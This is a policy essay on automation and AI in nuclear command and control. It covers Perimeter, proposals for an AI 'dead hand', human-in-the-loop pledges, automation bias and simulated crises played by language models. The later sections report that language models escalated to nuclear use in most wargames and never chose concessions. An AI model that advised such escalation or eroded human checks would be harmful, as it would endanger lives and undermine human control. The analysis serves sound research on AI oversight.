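Hoffman describes a test in November 1984 in which a command rocket sent its signal to a missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile launched.

He also reports that the designers considered a version without the duty officers and that the leadership rejected it. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile specialist, told an American interviewer in the 1990s that he had helped design an automatic trigger but that the General Staff turned it down. These are the memories of a few former insiders, recorded after the Cold War, and outsiders have no technical documents to check them against. Secondary accounts also vary. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) cite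 Hoffman when they write that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders had given the order. They do not mention the officers in the bunker. They add that a retired general of Russia's missile forces has described the system as improved and still working.

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The secrecy around the system fits this explanation, because Perimeter could reassure Soviet generals who might otherwise have pressed for launch on warning, but could not deter Americans who had never heard of it. Waiting for explosions that shake the ground also protects against false alarms like the one Petrov faced, which was caused by sunlight on clouds.

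The tests for explosions and for contact with the leadership are not independent, because a nuclear explosion can cut communications. During a crisis, a single warhead that went off by accident or came from a third country might satisfy both tests, leaving only the duty officers to prevent a launch.

McKittrick's plan removes the last people who could stop a launch, while Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, bypassed the silo crews but kept a few officers in the bunker to decide whether to launch. Their position would have been worse than Captain Lawson's, because the silence from above that he takes as a reason to hold back was one of Perimeter's conditions for launching. The officers could still have waited or refused, as a machine would not, but nobody knows whether they would have.

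### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, revived the idea of automatic retaliation in 2019, acknowledging that it would remind readers of WOPR. They argue first that warning times are shrinking. A hypersonic cruise missile might give six minutes' warning, compared with about 30 for a land-based ballistic missile, and a stealthy cruise missile might give almost none. If Russia or China believed that the president could not respond in time, deterrence would weaken even if the belief was wrong.

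They propose that the president choose responses in advance. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. The best argument for this is that a person still makes the decision, but at a calmer moment. A president who has spent weeks with advisers on a set of responses may well choose better than one who has six minutes in the middle of the night. The alternatives Lowther and McGiffin consider are also unattractive: absorbing a first strike with more survivable forces, attacking first on intelligence of an imminent strike, and threatening adversaries with equally short warning times to push them towards arms control. They admit that AI often fails and that no system can learn nuclear war by practice, and they say their main concern is not which remedy the country chooses. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up their solution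 as giving AI control of the launch button, which describes the system fairly but makes them sound more committed to it than they are.

The weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, disputes the threat itself. Over a long distance, Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time. During the Cold War, submarines off the coast could already threaten Washington with cruise missiles. American missile submarines at sea would survive an attack on the capital. He recommends mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, and perhaps sealed instructions aboard submarines. Sealed instructions would also fix a decision in advance, but a submarine's officers would open them and act on them.

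Lowther and McGiffin also treat two problems that need different solutions as one. If the problem is that the president may be killed, a system can wait for explosions, as Perimeter did, and then retaliate with submarines. Only silo missiles and bombers need an order before the warheads land. To save them, the American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, which would expose it to every false alarm that Perimeter's sensors were meant to exclude. Faster decisions also would not help against a missile that no sensor had detected.

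O'Brien's most serious objection is that the system could not count on accurate data in a war. Lowther and McGiffin mention the program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go program always has the correct position of every piece. An enemy would feed false information to American sensors and destroy some of them. A system that treated lost data as a sign of attack might launch because a cable had failed, while one that ignored the loss might miss the decapitation strike it was built to answer. AI has improved greatly since 2019, but a more capable system would still need a rule for missing data, and the right rule depends on what the enemy is doing.

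Governments may want such a system anyway. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that states that doubt their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation.

### Are automated threats more believable?

A government might also automate its forces to make threats more convincing. A threat of nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing the launch to a computer might have the same effect, and tested the idea in three experiments in Britain.

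All the participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. They first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO attacked his troops in this way. There were two versions of the threat. In the human-controlled version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected such an attack. Western intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Members of the public read one version of the threat, and the Members of Parliament read both in random order.

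Explicit threats worked better than the vague one. In the first public sample, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for defying it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The evidence that automation made threats more effective was less consistent.

| Sample | Was the automated threat more credible than the human-controlled one? | Did it reduce support for defying Russia? | Did it seem more likely to cause an accident? |
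|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No: 39.1% against 38.5% average estimated chance of use | Yes, by about 9 points | Not significantly: 28.2% against 26.3% |

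Schwartz and Horowitz told participants in the first experiment that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They left that sentence out of the other two experiments, which made those harder tests. Oddly, the automated threat made MPs more cautious without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. The effect was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, so it is weak support for the theory.

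Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings do not suggest that states should build automated launch systems, which could make nuclear use more likely. They worry that leaders will be tempted to build them, and suggest international limits on automation in nuclear command.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the case for Perimeter or for Lowther and McGiffin's system, because those systems are meant to respond to a nuclear attack, while Putin's threat in the scenario protects an invasion. The scenario also assured participants that the automated system was on. Real governments could not easily verify that an enemy's software had no hidden override.

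Credibility and safety can even conflict, since a threat that nobody can call off is frightening partly because nobody can call it off after a mistake. Measuring safety would require evidence of how often the system misidentified something harmless as an attack, and whether anyone could stop it in time. The public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely and the MPs saw no clear difference, but both groups could only guess, so a survey cannot show which was right.

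## What "human in the loop" means for AI in nuclear command

Supporters and critics of AI in nuclear command mostly agree that a human must stay in the loop. McKittrick could have said that his plan in *WarGames* met this requirement, since the president would still have decided whether to launch. How much control a human in the loop has depends on whether that person judges the warning, decides to launch or carries out the order, and on what they are able to do in that role.

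### What people use the film to show

In November 2024, General Anthony Cotton, the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), SAC's successor, tried to reassure people about his plans for AI. Some had taken his earlier remarks to mean that he wanted it to decide on nuclear war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he replied that his headquarters had no WOPR and never would. He wanted AI to sort through data that would otherwise go to waste and to help him give the president options in minutes, not hours. His denial applies to WOPR's attempt to get the launch codes, but his plans are closer to its other job, informing the people who decide.

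Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, titled a post about his experiments with language models in nuclear crises *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), after WOPR's best-known line. He uses the film to interest readers, but his argument doesn't depend on it. In *Which games not to play*, Crick (2026) used the missile officers in the film's opening scene to consider the limits of delegating to AI. Desai, in *The 'War Games' problem*, read the film as a warning about software agents that have a goal but no limits on how they pursue it.

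Philipp Rombach thinks scholars rely too much on *WarGames*. In his chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he finds that they cite the film to show the danger of automatic retaliation and to show that hackers could get into nuclear command systems. He objects that the film's technology is 40 years old and that WOPR eventually learns that nuclear war is unwinnable. The second objection is weak, because WOPR learns this only after it has nearly started a war. Rombach is more persuasive when he argues that starting from the worst case distracts people from likelier uses of AI, such as early warning and maintenance.

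The clearest effect of WarGames on policy concerned hackers. Rombach recounts that President Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether the film's plot was plausible, and heard a week later that the real problem was much worse. In 1984 the administration issued a classified directive on the security of government computers.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the machine has started. One system can use a different arrangement for each of the three acts.

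| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a warning | An officer must confirm the warning before it goes further | Software passes the warning up, and an officer can withdraw it | The software's verdict goes straight to the president |
| Deciding to launch | The president must choose to launch | The system follows a prepared plan unless the president stops it in time | The system launches when preset conditions are met |
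| Carrying out the order | Crews must turn keys | Missiles obey the president's code unless a crew blocks them | Missiles obey the code, and no crew can block them |

McKittrick's plan keeps the president in the loop to decide whether to launch, but removes the crews who would carry out the order. Petrov may have been only on the loop, if the Soviet system was already passing the alarm to his superiors while he assessed it.

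American officials have sometimes blurred these differences. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials insist that people be in "or at least on the loop". The distinction matters far more for a launch than for a maintenance schedule, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, and a supervisor on the loop who hesitates has in effect approved the launch.

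Being in the loop can also mean very little, as it would have for the president under Garwin's scheme. A person who must approve an action is a real check only if they have time to think, some evidence that does not come from the machine, and permission to say no. Captain Lawson can refuse but has no evidence. A president who sees only a software summary would have the authority to refuse but little more evidence than Lawson.

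### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest of the main commitments in a 2022 UN working paper. They promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. This appears to cover all three acts, because judging a warning informs the decision. But each government can decide which actions are "critical", and might not include the filtering of satellite data by software. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the working paper does not mention AI. He adds that the State Department put a similar promise in a draft declaration on military AI but left it out of the final version.

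American law is narrower. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This policy protects the human role in launching missiles that McKittrick wanted to remove, but it is a statement of policy that a later Congress could drop.

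According to the White House summary, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding. It covers only that decision, so a government could replace every launch crew with a computer and let software judge every warning without contradicting its wording.

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It urges nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control, but it is not binding.

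Donald Trump and Xi reached a wider but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describing it on television. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The two versions differ in scope, and neither mentions nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch is plainly a major military action. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since it could describe an officer who switched the system on the week before. We can't tell from a spoken summary which meaning the two presidents intended.

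Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is not a party to the 2022 statement or to either understanding with China. According to TechSpot, a State Department official said in 2024 that the United States would welcome a commitment from Russia.

### Is the launch decision the main danger?

The argument for making these promises binding is that they guard against the worst possible mistake and require governments to give up very little, because none admits to wanting an AI that launches missiles. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it easy to disavow such a system but have made no formal commitments to renounce it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of a more dangerous era unless states agree to new restraints.

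AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to let a machine choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone start a nuclear war. It adds that Biden and Xi could so easily agree to rule this out because neither would ever have considered it.

This is probably right about a healthy president on an ordinary day, but it leaves out a leader who expects to die before he can decide. Lowther and McGiffin were thinking partly of that leader when they made their proposal, which they repeated in 2024. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) return to the other motive, making threats more effective. The pledge therefore rules out something a government might one day want, and a government that wanted it badly would also have the strongest reason to cheat. The Federation of American Scientists'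 *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, accepts the pledge but thinks AI's influence on human decisions is the more likely danger. He headed the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019, when he publicly rejected Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a speech given in September, he argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true", even when it has no authority over the weapons.

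His article from the previous year explains how this could happen outside the nuclear system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on a rival's submarines. If the summary is wrong, the error could pass into a wider assessment, then into the advice that nuclear planners receive. By then, nobody may know that a model was involved. The officers would still confirm the warning, the president would still decide and the crews would still turn their keys, so every promise about humans in the loop would be kept. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

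How much AI is already in the system depends on what counts as AI. Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, while the Federation of American Scientists reports that simpler forms are already used in areas including early-warning sensors. These findings are probably compatible in technical terms, but a treaty would need to define AI.

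Perry World House agrees with Shanahan that the danger goes beyond a machine that launches by itself. It argues that the military effects of AI come from how organisations train people and build new tools into their routines. It is still looking for measures that Washington and Beijing might both accept, and it argues that militaries absorb technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years.

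The two positions are compatible, and the pledge looks worth having. It would do harm only if governments treated it as a substitute for finding out where AI already affects what their leaders are told.

### Automation bias

Shanahan's worry rests partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The best-known military examples, both described by Rombach, come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an Iraqi missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was faulty or switched off. The system was in a semi-autonomous mode, so it fired only after people authorised the shot.

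Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April, interference caused a Patriot system to show a false ballistic missile track. The crew switched the battery from standby to ready, which amounted to an order to fire because the rest of the system was still set to engage automatically. The Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18. The people involved had moved from being in the loop to something closer to being on the loop, apparently without understanding the difference.

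Army investigators concluded that automation bias had played a critical role. The second case looks at least as much like the result of a badly designed switch, and two accidents cannot show how often crews defer to a machine when they should not. Rombach objects to using them as a general argument against AI, because he says the operators had too little training and air defences have had far more practice since then. He is right that better training and displays can reduce the problem. But in these accidents, requiring human approval did not prevent a mistaken launch.

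A small calculation shows how quickly deference weakens a human check. Suppose that an officer who compares a false warning with the raw data wrongly accepts it 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that in a share *d* of cases he trusts the software and does not look. The share of false warnings that get past him is then

*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.01.

A system that is nearly always right can be hard to supervise, because an officer who has seen it proved correct a thousand times has little reason to check it again. In an invented example, an officer who always checks lets through 1 per cent of the system's errors. If he skips one check in ten, 10.9 per cent get through, and if he skips half of them, 50.5 per cent do.

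The officers of 1979 and 1980 checked the summary because they had raw feeds to compare it with. If AI combined those feeds into one assessment and officers could no longer see the originals, they would have no basis for disagreeing with it.

### Could AI help a president decide?

A president facing a launch-on-warning decision would have minutes to absorb the sensor reports, the state of American forces and a set of options. People do this badly under stress, and the stress would exist even without AI. Cotton said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* that AI could give leaders more "decision space". Rombach cites scholars who think that collecting and combining sensor data faster could lengthen the time available under attack. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, suggests that AI could help leaders understand how a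 crisis might escalate, while leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons with them.

If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, software that cuts staff work from ten minutes to four could give the president six more minutes to decide. But Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and a command that prizes speed might expect an answer sooner instead. The president would then decide as hurriedly as before, using a summary that fewer people had checked.

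Software that tracks which bombers are ready to fly carries less risk than software that estimates whether an adversary is bluffing, because staff can verify the bomber data every day, while nobody can check the estimate until the crisis is over. The second kind of software might be more valuable to a president if it worked, but automation bias would also do the most damage there.

### Language models in simulated crises

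Payne's experiments give some idea of how language models reason about such judgements. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It picked from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full strategic nuclear war, without knowing what its opponent was choosing. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

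At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Models threatened strategic attack in 76 per cent. They reached full strategic war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the move it had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions.

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. That is nearly true, although Hill and Gerras (2026), writing for the US Army War College, have asked whether an AI built to minimise human risk might decide more compassionately than a leader aided by one. Payne's results matter more for AI that advises leaders, because a model that never considers a concession would be a poor adviser to a president looking for a way out.

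The cause of the escalation is contested. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with an old border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only when that side received the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

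League and Dawson suggest that the aims built into a game may cause escalation. They cite an essay by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie that instead blames training texts full of coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their study also differed from Payne's in more than the objective, because their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu.

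Payne's data support both explanations. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, which suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. But models also differed from one another in the same scenario. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic attack.

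To separate the causes, researchers would need to run the same models many times with and without a set objective, and with and without a menu. They would also need people to play the same games, because there is no human result to compare with the 95 per cent figure, and any player may take risks in a game that they would avoid in life. They should also test current models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones than those Payne tested.

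If League and Dawson are even partly right, a model's advice in a crisis would depend heavily on how a staff officer worded the request. An officer who asked how to win before a deadline might receive a plan for nuclear strikes, while a colleague who asked how to end the crisis might receive a plan for talks. A president who saw only the answer could not tell which question the officer had asked.
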